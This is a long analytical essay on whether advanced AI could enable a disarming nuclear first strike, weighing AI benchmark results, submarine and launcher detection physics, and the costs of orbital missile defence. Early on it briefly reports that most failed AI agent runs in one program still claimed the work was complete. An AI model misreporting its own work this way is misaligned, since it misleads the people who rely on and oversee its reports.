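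The same results bear on the calculation about a billion scientists, which assumed that their ideas were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 45 per cent of the projects at least once in three tries. If all the projects had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have solved 62 per cent. Different models also share blind spots. In an easy test that Google researchers published in November 2026, 15 of 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle but nearly always solved its three close variants. A billion copies of one system would therefore be equivalent to fewer than a billion independent scientists, though superintelligent copies might vary more than today's models do.

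Someone also has to recognise the good ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites a test of 97 complete scientific workflows in which the best systems finished 20. Three quarters of failed agent runs in one widely used program still ended with a message that the work was complete. A government with a very large number of such agents would receive many false reports of success along with any real ones.

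AI models are also weak at designing experiments. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated copies of real laboratories, the strongest model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was to accept an explanation without running the test that would distinguish it from rival explanations. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests the planning of laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 led with 59 per cent. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found what its title states, which casts doubt on the hope that AI can tell in advance which untried weapon will work.

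AI has done much better at predicting nature from plentiful data. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that would normally take about a decade. The model also works from weather data far coarser than forecasters thought necessary, and its developers don't fully understand why. This is probably the best public evidence that AI could find submarines or launchers by analysing data governments already hold, because the model got more out of existing data than experts thought it contained.

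But nobody conceals storms, and the record covers nearly 5,000 of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that developers of early-warning systems have to train on simulations because nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Aiming at a truck also requires far more precision than storm forecasts provide. Google DeepMind reports an average error of around 100 kilometres for a storm's position three days ahead, which is accurate enough to be very useful to a coastal town deciding whether to evacuate.

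Attackers would also need AI to be right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the Google test with the spatial puzzle, has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and the most common fault was misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture. Longer reasoning raised one model's consistency score by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

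Analysts who search satellite images for partly hidden launchers face similar difficulties. The test overstates them in one respect, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people working with pen and paper got the original question in each group right 91 per cent of the time, so the best models already beat an unaided person on a single try. An intelligence agency would also use image-analysis systems built for the purpose. The result is a reason not to trust a general-purpose model to find every launcher, but it does not show what a specialised one could do.

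The gap between tests and practice was clearest in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of virology tasks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but 5.2 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

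So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, whereas a state weapons programme would employ experts, and the models of late 2026 are far more advanced. The trial is good evidence that a high test score can fail to turn into practical success, but it doesn't show how large that gap is now.

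### AI in military service

Armed forces already use AI, mostly to help people understand a situation and decide what to do. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) adds that some 550 staff used Maven in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. This is a complete and tested system, several levels above anything proposed for disarming a nuclear power, but it is meant to speed up headquarters work. Better information might make existing weapons more effective, but Maven's readiness is not evidence of whether an AI-designed weapon would work.

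In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it. This admission is more credible because OpenAI sells the technology and has little reason to play it down. However, it predates the Navier–Stokes proof and most of the other results above.

Military users can also trust AI too much. Biddle cites a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model in spring 2026 to produce an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the time when people believe a technology works better than it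 does a "hype period", and the reverse a "trust gap". During a hype period, a government might launch a disarming strike with a system that isn't good enough to carry it out. The ship incident is evidence of that danger, but it doesn't show that such a strike could succeed.

### What outsiders cannot see

These results are all public, and there may be better systems that have not been disclosed. Navies do not publish how well they can track submarines. AI companies run models internally before releasing them, and the public learned of the break-ins at other companies only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them.

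Published tests can also understate or overstate capability. You et al. found that nine of the 168 runs they audited had failed because of grading errors, and correcting these raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 15 to 20 per cent. They also stopped every run after ten hours, although the original projects had taken about 270 days on average. Chandra et al. initially overcounted GPT-6 Astra's mistakes by several, until experts found errors in their own solutions. But their test may also have overstated the model's ability, because some of those experts had used AI to solve their problems, which may have leaked the answers, and many problems were variations on published papers. Tests that need checkable answers also leave out questions that don't have them, and those may be the most important questions for weapons.

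Missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that the evidence would have appeared if the claim were true. For example, someone might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state already has a certain weapon, and that a real weapon would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving signs that outsiders notice. If there are no signs, the probability should fall to about 1 per cent. If a real weapon had only a 10 per cent chance of leaving such signs, the probability should fall only to about 9 per cent.

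Someone who says the proof of a weapon is classified may be telling the truth. A reader who cannot see that proof should still rate the weapon only as highly as the public evidence supports, but allow for more uncertainty when the weapon would be easy to hide. Better analysis of satellite images that a government already holds, for example, would be easier to hide than a shield of interceptors.

If a weapon is forecast for 2035 or later, its absence in 2026 is no evidence against the forecast, because it would be absent whether the forecast was right or wrong. A forecaster can make the claim testable sooner by naming earlier signs to look for. For example, if the United States is going to track every Russian missile submarine by the end of 2035, it would have to follow a single quiet one for days on end some years before that. The navy would keep such a trial secret, but outsiders might notice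 the orders for ocean sensors, or see Russia keeping its submarines closer to home.

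## Testing the physics: finding and destroying every nuclear weapon

Analysts can already check much of the case for a disarming first strike without knowing how capable AI will become, because they know how sound travels in seawater and how far a truck can drive between two satellite pictures.

### How reliable the attack must be

Suppose the rival has 100 hidden targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In general, with *n* targets and a probability *p* of destroying each, it is *p*ⁿ.

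| Hidden targets | Chance that none survives, at 99 per cent each | Chance needed against each for 90 per cent overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 per cent | 97.9 per cent |
| 20 | 82 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 300 | 5 per cent | 99.96 per cent |

The number of hidden targets depends mostly on how alarmed the rival is. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a few submarines at sea. The number of hidden targets is then near the top of the table. In a crisis, the launchers disperse and more submarines leave port.

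An attacker willing to accept a few survivors needs much less reliability against each target. If each of the 100 targets has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, there is a 92 per cent chance that no more than two survive. But while a mobile launcher has one missile, a submarine could launch more than a hundred warheads, so one survivor may be enough to deter an attack. Putting so many weapons in one hull also creates a risk for the defender. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls the submarine force the most survivable part of the American arsenal and also the most brittle, because the loss of one submarine removes all its missiles at once. A country with only one submarine on patrol could lose its whole sea-based force that way.

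The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. But a mistaken belief about what a Russian submarine sounds like would affect the search for all of them. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker's method is sound and destroys each target with probability 0.999. In the other 5 per cent, it has a hidden flaw and destroys each with probability 0.82. The average is still 99 per cent per target, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 37 to 86 per cent.

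Shared errors can therefore make a perfect strike more likely than in the simple calculation. But they also create a one-in-twenty chance that about 18 weapons survive, which would almost never happen if the misses were independent. The method has only a 95 per cent chance of being sound, so the chance of complete success stays below 95 per cent however well the attacker prepares for individual targets.

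### What a submarine gives away

Radar finds ships and aircraft easily but is almost useless against a submerged submarine. Salt water conducts electricity, so a radar wave sets up currents in it and loses nearly all its energy within centimetres. Navies therefore rely mainly on sound to find submarines, because it travels much further in water, especially at low frequencies.

Passive sonar detects the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Its range depends heavily on the submarine's speed. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between two Japanese islands. The study estimated that a long American listening array on the seabed would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed behind a ship at only 1 to 6 kilometres. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they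 sometimes collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Background noise in the sea makes submarines harder to hear. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, this noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has been raising it by about 10 decibels, or tenfold in power, every ten years. Stefanick finds that such variations can affect detection range more than decades of work to make submarines quieter.

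Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary instruments can detect this at about one kilometre, and some researchers claim that new quantum sensors can do so at six. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so it is 216 times weaker at six kilometres than at one. Doubling the six-kilometre range would require a sensor eight times as sensitive, which would also be easier to fool with a decoy that has a similar magnetic field.

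Radar satellites can look for signs of a submarine on the sea surface. A moving hull creates turbulence and mixes warmer and colder layers of water, and some of this disturbance may reach the surface and change the pattern of the waves. In simulations by Chinese researchers, the chance of seeing the effect fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly and try to stay deep. Stefanick found no evidence that any satellite radar could reliably find them in the open ocean, though he thinks the method might work against fast submarines in shallow water.

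Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, doesn't depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale says that it can find submarines within 200 metres of the surface and that China is working on a version that would reach 500. But clouds block it, and cover half to four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker could wait for clear weather, but the sky would have to be clear over every patrol area at once. Stefanick adds that any object about ten metres across would look like a submarine.

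Pimpale's most speculative candidate is the neutrino, a particle that passes through almost everything. By his figures, a submarine's reactor emits about 10¹⁸ neutrinos per second, and no shielding can stop them, but they are very hard to detect. Super-Kamiokande in Japan, one of the best-known detectors, uses 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a three-kilogram target, and by quantum effects that might allow even smaller detectors, though he says nobody knows whether such detectors are physically possible. Distance would still be a problem because neutrinos spread out in all directions. At 100 kilometres, about 800 per second from the reactor would cross each square centimetre of a detector, alongside some 65 billion from the sun, most of which have lower energies.

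### Searching the ocean

Even a good sensor has to come close enough. American missile submarines have access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and a submarine can move into an area that the searcher has just checked. For this reason the chance of finding it rises with time but never reaches 100 per cent. If *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, the chance of having found a submarine that moves at random after time *t* is

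1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*).

Reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine takes about three times as long as one full sweep, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes nearly seven times as long. Suppose there are 100 searchers, twice the number of attack submarines the US Navy had in 2022, and each moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 5 kilometres. Together they would need about twelve weeks to sweep 20 million square kilometres once, about eight months to reach 95 per cent, and about nineteen months to reach 99.9 per cent. They would also have to keep following each submarine they found while they looked for the others.

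The same formula explains the appeal of cheap underwater drones. With 10,000 searchers carrying equally sensitive instruments, a full sweep would take 20 hours, and the search would reach 99.9 per cent in about six days. This is physically possible, but small drones carry less sensitive instruments close to their own noisy motors, and most cannot stay at sea for long.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in much smaller areas near home, called bastions, which they can defend with ships, aircraft and seabed sensors. The defenders search for any intruder while it searches for a submarine. Suppose the defenders would take 40 days on average to find the intruder, and the intruder would take 40 days on average to find the submarine. Each is equally likely to succeed first. If the defenders install four times as many sensors and cut their average to 10 days, the chance that they find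 the intruder first rises to 80 per cent. Even an intruder already trailing the submarine isn't safe, because the submarine can lead it past the defenders' sensors.

### What AI can add and what it cannot

AI's most plausible contribution is to combine signals that are too weak to be useful alone. Averaging *n* independent measurements raises the ratio of signal to random noise from *s* to *s*√*n*. A signal one-hundredth as strong as the noise in one measurement would be five times as strong as the noise after averaging 250,000 measurements. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours how AI might combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellite radar and intercepted messages.

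But if the signal is absent, *s* is zero, and averaging doesn't help. The rule also requires the signal to stay the same while the measurements accumulate, but the submarine moves and the sea distorts sound differently from moment to moment. Noise that reaches every sensor at once, from a storm or deliberate jamming, doesn't average out either.

False alarms set another limit. A search over a large area can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a submarine is present. If a system makes a million such decisions an hour and is wrong once in every 100,000 when only noise is present, it will report ten submarines an hour that don't exist. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real submarines. Better algorithms improve this trade-off, and Stefanick thinks combining raw data from several sensors before deciding whether a submarine is there would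 help. But he cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become too dense for a particular tracking system, it can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence would then need better sensors, or more of them, which someone would have to build and put in the sea.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

Pimpale accepts that no nation can find all of another's submarines today and that no single method will be decisive. He argues that satellites could search the whole ocean and underwater drones could follow any submarines they found, while AI combined the results. He thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI might build such a system in two to four years, because most of the improvements needed are in software or in physics that computers can simulate. He is least sure about mass production, since much of what factory workers know has never been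 written down for an AI to learn.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that the drones and sensors could cover enough ocean. Winter-Levy pointed out that some of the millions of sensors would have to be in waters the rival patrols, where its navy could sabotage them. A rival could also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia already advertises a drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works.

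They rely on Stefanick, who concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. He thinks drones are unlikely to be able to follow a submarine unnoticed in the next decade or two, because they would have to match its speed, stay very quiet and keep going for weeks. He also expects new sensors and drones to help defenders sooner than attackers, because defenders can install and supply them close to home.

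An article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, however, warns that underwater drones and other new technology threaten missile submarines. America's new Columbia-class submarines will serve until 2080, so Stefanick's 20 years cover less than half of the time they must stay hidden.

His forecast also assumes that the United States, Russia and China will improve their sensors at roughly the same pace. Someone who expects superintelligence to give one country a long lead rejects that assumption, as Pimpale does explicitly. The 20-year figure is therefore weak evidence against a claim about superintelligence. Stefanick's physics is much stronger evidence, because magnetic fields weaken with the cube of distance no matter which country leads in AI. It shows that transparent oceans would require a very large network of sensors as well as excellent analysis, but it doesn't rule out such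 a network.

### When America could follow Soviet submarines

The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War is a strong reason to doubt assurances that submarines are safe. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missiles had such a short range that many of the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy laid listening devices on the seabed there to find each submarine's rough position, and American submarines and aircraft then searched for its exact location. When longer-range missiles let the Soviet submarines stay near home in the 1980s, the Americans followed them with towed sonar arrays and tapped Soviet undersea cables.

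Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where" the Soviet missile submarines were. In remarks that Stefanick quotes, he also said the navy could have done something "quite serious" to them at very short notice.

Winter-Levy recommends the account by the scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the Soviet Union was slow to change its tactics and to make its submarines quieter. Their work is the best available evidence against the claim that a nuclear power will always adapt in time. It also shows that outsiders can be wrong for years about which side is winning, since the public learned only long afterwards how well Soviet submarines had been tracked.

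Still, Jeremiah was describing what his own navy believed, and it never had to act on that belief. The Soviet Union also had silos and mobile launchers, so even destroying every one of its submarines would not have disarmed it. Much of the American advantage has since disappeared. An American general told Congress in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were almost as quiet as American ones, and a retired naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the United States could not be sure of finding China's missile submarines in a crisis. The US Navy also has about half the 96 attack submarines it had in 1985. Stefanick thinks the old acoustic advantage is very unlikely to return.

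### Trucks on roads

Mobile launchers are physically much easier to detect, because they are large vehicles on land and radar can detect them through cloud and at night. Satellites have also become far cheaper. The French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s cost $200 million each and showed details ten metres across, while a current commercial model costs less than $5 million and shows details of half a metre (Fetter and Sankaran, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, 2024). A fleet of 21 of the newer satellites photographs a given place about six times a day.

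The longer the gap between satellite pictures, the larger the area to search for a moving launcher. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, somewhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle is about 35 square kilometres. Pimpale estimates that the gap between radar satellites is now about 30 minutes, and says the United States could already build a network that watches continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellites for such a network in 2028. AI is less essential here than at sea, but it could sort through far more images than human analysts can. Intelligence agencies also have plenty of pictures to train it on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

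Pimpale points out that an attacker may not have to follow the launchers, because in peacetime most of them sit in garrisons at known places. This is the weakest point in the Russian and Chinese forces, but their governments can change it by ordering the launchers out on patrol. Pimpale expects a state that had begun to doubt its submarines to keep its launchers on patrol, so an attacker's success in finding submarines would make the launchers harder to find.

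Once the launchers are out, cheap measures help conceal them. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and cloth over the mesh hides the road from cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could cover its patrol routes within months. Mountains shield deep valleys from side-looking radar, and decoys force the attacker to work out which vehicles are real launchers. If a country has 100 launchers and builds nine decoys for each, an AI that recognises 99 per cent of the real launchers would still miss one on average. To follow every vehicle instead, it would have to track 1,000. Lalwani added that the defender could also attack the satellites in a crisis.

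The seeker can respond with new sensors, such as ones that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender with sealed tunnels. Pimpale argues that this contest would eventually turn cheap, mobile launchers into an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like schemes that the United States considered and abandoned in the 1980s. That would be a real loss for the defender, but it would not disarm it. The danger is greatest earlier, if the attacker has a working sensor network before the defender has put up any mesh.

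### The missiles that may already have left

An attacker doesn't have to search for silos, but a victim that launches on warning could empty them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the victim's sensors must detect the attack, and its leaders must understand the report and decide whether to launch. Crews must then receive the order, launch the missiles, and get them clear of the area. A delay at any step may be enough to lose the missiles.

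Pimpale rates shortening or confusing this process as the easiest part of a disarming strike and the least dependent on AI. Even so, the attacker can't know what the victim will do. In 2024 Russia announced that reliable information about a massive launch against it could justify using nuclear weapons, and a Chinese military text also describes retaliating before enemy warheads land. American policy has long been to avoid relying on such a launch while keeping opponents unsure whether it would happen. If the victim has a 30 per cent chance of firing in time, the chance of a perfect strike can't exceed 70 per cent, even if the attacker knows where every weapon is.

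A government that prepares to launch sooner and on less evidence makes a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from a cloud as an American attack.

Preparing the strike could also reveal it. Pimpale estimates that preparation would take months of coordination across several branches of the armed forces, and that any leak would probably lead the victim to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. The attacker would then face many more hidden targets than it had planned for.

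### Can the defender keep up?

The technologies that expose nuclear forces can also protect them. Fetter and Sankaran expect large fleets of small satellites to make launchers easier to track. They also expect these fleets to replace the few big satellites that early warning and communications now depend on, which would make both more resilient. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon grants that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike if the victim changed nothing, but he expects the victim to respond and thinks it has many ways to do so even without AGI of its own. He passes on a suggestion to move missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal, Superior or Qinghai, where foreign submarines can't follow. But a lake is a far smaller place to hide than an ocean, so the move would offer less protection against satellites.

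Fearon draws on Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that AI helps deception more than detection. Geist thinks that combining the data needed to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, because too much information is missing and the number of possibilities grows too quickly. The defender can increase that number by making more decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right. Results about what computers can't solve usually concern the hardest cases or exact answers, and computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. But an approximate answer may not be good enough for a disarming strike, where missing one submarine in ten could be a catastrophe.

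Geist's argument about the two sides' goals is stronger. The attacker has to be nearly certain about every weapon, so the defender only has to create doubt about a few. If both had equally good AI, this would strongly favour the defender.

Pimpale replies that the attacker and defender may not have equally good AI. The attacker would work on an answer to each countermeasure while the defender was still building it, and a state with better AI could go through that cycle faster. The defender also may not know what it needs to hide. If an AI finds that Russian submarines leave a faint trace that nobody else has noticed, Russian engineers can't design a decoy to copy it. This is one way the windows of vulnerability that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe could open.

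The defender can respond to this kind of surprise without knowing which sensor the attacker has improved. It can send more submarines to sea, move its launchers at random, build more missiles, or prepare to launch sooner, and a government can order some of these steps in days. The defender does have to suspect that something is wrong, but governments tend to be suspicious about this. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), the US Navy worried for decades that Moscow would learn to find its submarines, although concealment had so far kept them safe. Those worries are poor evidence that submarines will soon be easy to find, but they make it unlikely that a nuclear power would do nothing during years of rapid progress in AI.

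A faster innovator would therefore have its best chance against a country that had few submarines at sea and kept its launchers in garrison, if the innovator made its discovery in secret and used it before anyone became suspicious. Against Russia or China on alert, the attacker would need 99.9 per cent reliability against each of perhaps a hundred targets, and nobody has published a sensor or an algorithm that comes close to that at sea. Pimpale doesn't expect the search to be perfect either, and relies on missile defence to stop whatever the attacker misses.

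## Testing the cost: shooting down the missiles that survive

According to Pimpale's figures, an attacker who misses a single submarine could face up to 20 missiles, each with as many as eight warheads. The attacker would then have to defend itself against the state it struck. Interceptors have hit missiles in flight before, so shooting them down is physically possible. But even a defence that works is of little use if that state can defeat it by buying a few more missiles.

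Analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10 to 1 against the defence, so the rival can win by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the ratio becomes 1 to 10 and the rival runs out of money first.

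The idea has long been part of American policy. In *Dome of Delusion*, Moric (2025) recalls that in 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, said a missile defence must work, survive an attack on itself, and be cost effective "at the margin". The last condition means that stopping one more missile must cost less than building it.

Pimpale's example uses one interceptor per missile. But his plan relies heavily on orbital interceptors, and the defender has to buy hundreds or thousands of those for every missile it wants to stop.

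### Why orbit takes so many

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and re-enters the atmosphere in the last minute. The best time to hit it is while the engines burn, called the boost phase, because the exhaust is easy to see and one hit can destroy all the warheads before the missile releases them. Interceptors on land or at sea can't get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, but satellites can because they pass overhead.

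The trouble is that a satellite in low orbit can't stay over one place. An interceptor that flies at four kilometres a second covers less than 500 kilometres in two minutes, so only the few satellites that happen to be nearby can help. The rest are over oceans or other continents. A rough estimate of the number needed in orbit for each missile is

*A* ÷ (π × (*v* × *t*)²),

where *A* is the area the satellites fly over, *v* is the interceptor's speed, and *t* is the time between the interceptor's release and the end of the missile's burn.

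*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a paper by Stein, Lewis and Lair published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in September 2026, uses a model of this kind. In one case, a hypothetical North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds. If the interceptor leaves 30 seconds after launch, it has 70 seconds to fly and can reach 280 kilometres. Satellites whose orbits reach North Korea's latitude pass over about 350 million square kilometres of the Earth, so the defender needs about 1,400 interceptors in orbit for each missile. A missile that burns for 190 seconds would require only about 270, because the area each interceptor can cover grows with the square of its flight time.

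### What the physicists and the budget office counted

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimate. The society, the main American organisation of physicists, considered a salvo of ten solid-fuel missiles modelled on North Korea's Hwasong-18. Stopping them would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit if the system fired almost automatically, and about 36,000 if commanders had 30 seconds to decide. Liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, so stopping ten of them would take about 4,000 interceptors with near-automatic firing, or about 5,500 with the 30-second delay.

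*Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025), a summary by two of the physicists who led the study, estimates that countering the solid-fuel salvo would take about 40,000 interceptors, which would cost about $1 trillion to build and launch. That cost is consistent with the study's assumptions that each interceptor and its housing weigh 600 kilograms and that each tonne costs $32–54 million to build and put in orbit. For 40,000 interceptors, the total is between $770 billion and $1.3 trillion.

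Those inputs include launch prices from 2012, which are far above today's. Even if launches were free, the hardware would still cost roughly $460–770 billion. Other assumptions favour the defence. In the count of 36,000, every interceptor works, the enemy uses no countermeasures, and the system doesn't try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states.

In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of programmes for Congress, put the cost of 1,000 to 2,000 interceptors, enough to defend against one or two liquid-fuel missiles, at $161–542 billion over 20 years. In May 2026 it published a larger estimate, for a constellation that could take two shots at each of ten missiles. According to details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the constellation would have 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million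 each. Because thin air drags the satellites down within about five years, the government would have to build about 30,000 over two decades. The total cost would be $743 billion, of which launches account for less than 5 per cent.

CBO's constellation is much smaller than the physicists' for the same number of missiles. Stein and colleagues think this is because CBO assumed interceptors would be fired about 15 seconds after a missile launch, although CBO doesn't say so. Nobody could check in that time whether the rocket was carrying a warhead or a satellite.

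### How far the price would have to fall

Lamb and Grego's figures imply that the defender needs 4,000 satellites and $100 billion for each missile in the salvo. CBO's figures imply 780 satellites and $74 billion over 20 years for each missile. The American Physical Society puts the price of one more missile at about $20 million, while Moric estimates $42 million with a silo and maintenance. By Lamb and Grego's figures, a rival that spent $20 million on another missile could force the defender to spend $100 billion, or 5,000 times as much.

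| Price of one satellite | Where the price comes from | Cost of stopping one more missile, at 4,000 satellites each | Ratio to a $20 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Lamb and Grego's totals | $100 billion | 5,000 to 1 |
| $2.5 million | The same, after a tenfold cut | $10 billion | 500 to 1 |
| $1.3 million, before launch | Stein and colleagues' lowest case | $5.2 billion | 260 to 1 |
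| $200,000 | Pimpale | $800 million | 40 to 1 |
| $5,000 | Needed for parity | $20 million | 1 to 1 |

Using Moric's missile price would halve all these ratios and raise the satellite price needed for parity to about $10,000. That amount would still have to cover a rocket, a heat-seeking sensor and the launch to orbit.

Pimpale's price for an interceptor is by far the lowest anyone has proposed. He assumes that a one-tonne interceptor would cost $100,000 to launch, at $100 a kilogram on a fully reusable rocket. For construction, he starts with a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a design from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which comes to $0.9–1.5 million in today's money. He then guesses that mass production and AI would cut this to about $100,000, for a total of $200,000. CBO's average satellite costs 110 times as much. Stein and colleagues call even $1.3 million unlikely, and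 note that the Navy's nearest equivalent, the ship-launched SM-3 Block IIA, costs about $30 million.

At Pimpale's price, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion. Replacing a fifth of them each year would add $4 billion annually. If that price is right, the United States could afford the plan, even though it fails Nitze's test at the margin.

### One submarine or a whole missile field

If stopping each missile takes 4,000 satellites, 100,000 satellites would stop 25 missiles launched together from one area. Pimpale more cautiously assumes 10,000 satellites per missile, which would lower the number stopped to ten.

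A state that planned a first strike could do better than either figure suggests, because it would expect retaliation and could authorise its satellites in advance to fire at any launch from enemy territory. Removing the 30-second decision time lowers the American Physical Society's estimate to 1,600 satellites per missile, so 100,000 satellites could stop about 60 missiles, or about 30 with two shots at each. The society also calculates that new satellites move into position within about 200 seconds. Pimpale says a submarine fires about one missile a minute, so the defence would face only three or four from each submarine before the new satellites arrived.

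The constellation is therefore large enough, on paper, to deal with one missed submarine. But if two interceptors are fired at each missile and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of hitting, the chance of stopping all 20 missiles is only 82 per cent. A submarine in the Barents Sea would also be too far north for the physicists' satellites, and orbits that reached it would spread the interceptors over about a third more of the Earth.

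Pimpale's constellation could not stop a full salvo. According to Stein and colleagues, China has 110 silos near Hami in an area of about 800 square kilometres. If all their missiles launched at once, the defence would need 440,000 satellites, or 4,000 per missile. Pimpale's constellation would stop about 25 missiles, or perhaps 60 with advance authorisation, so at least 50 would escape from that field alone. China has built two more fields of similar size. Pimpale calls defence against an intact arsenal implausible, and designed his constellation for what he calls a weakened second strike. If the victim launches on warning, the shield therefore faces far more missiles than it can stop.

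A successful strike also changes the cost-exchange ratio. If it destroys nine out of ten missiles, the rival has to buy ten more, for $200–420 million, to add one to the salvo that the shield faces. Pimpale's figure of $800 million for the defender to counter each missile is two to four times that, and with advance authorisation the two sides would spend close to the same amount. This is the best economic case for combining a strike with a shield, but it leaves out what the defender pays to destroy the other nine missiles. It also depends on satellites costing $200,000 each. At $2.5 million each and 4,000 satellites per missile, the defender would still pay at least 24 times as much as the rival.

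### Can AI make interceptors ten times cheaper?

Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in military costs depends on how much aerospace work is office work. His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development, mostly engineers' pay and analysis, accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Finance, legal work, sales and other administration account for another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing and launching rockets, including materials, technicians and some engineers.

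If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, they would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale replies that the price of bought-in parts also mostly covers intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, even though its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. The rest covers design and testing. He expects larger savings in defence, where companies also pay for extra paperwork and for staff with security clearances.

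The star tracker shows that parts can become much cheaper, but it is weaker evidence that AI would be the cause. Pimpale says the star tracker is expensive because the manufacturer spreads its design costs over few sales. A company that made 100,000 would solve most of that problem without AI. The cost-exchange ratio depends on the price of the next interceptor, and cheaper design barely changes that price at such volumes. AI would have to make the factory cheaper, and Pimpale is least sure about that part of the plan.

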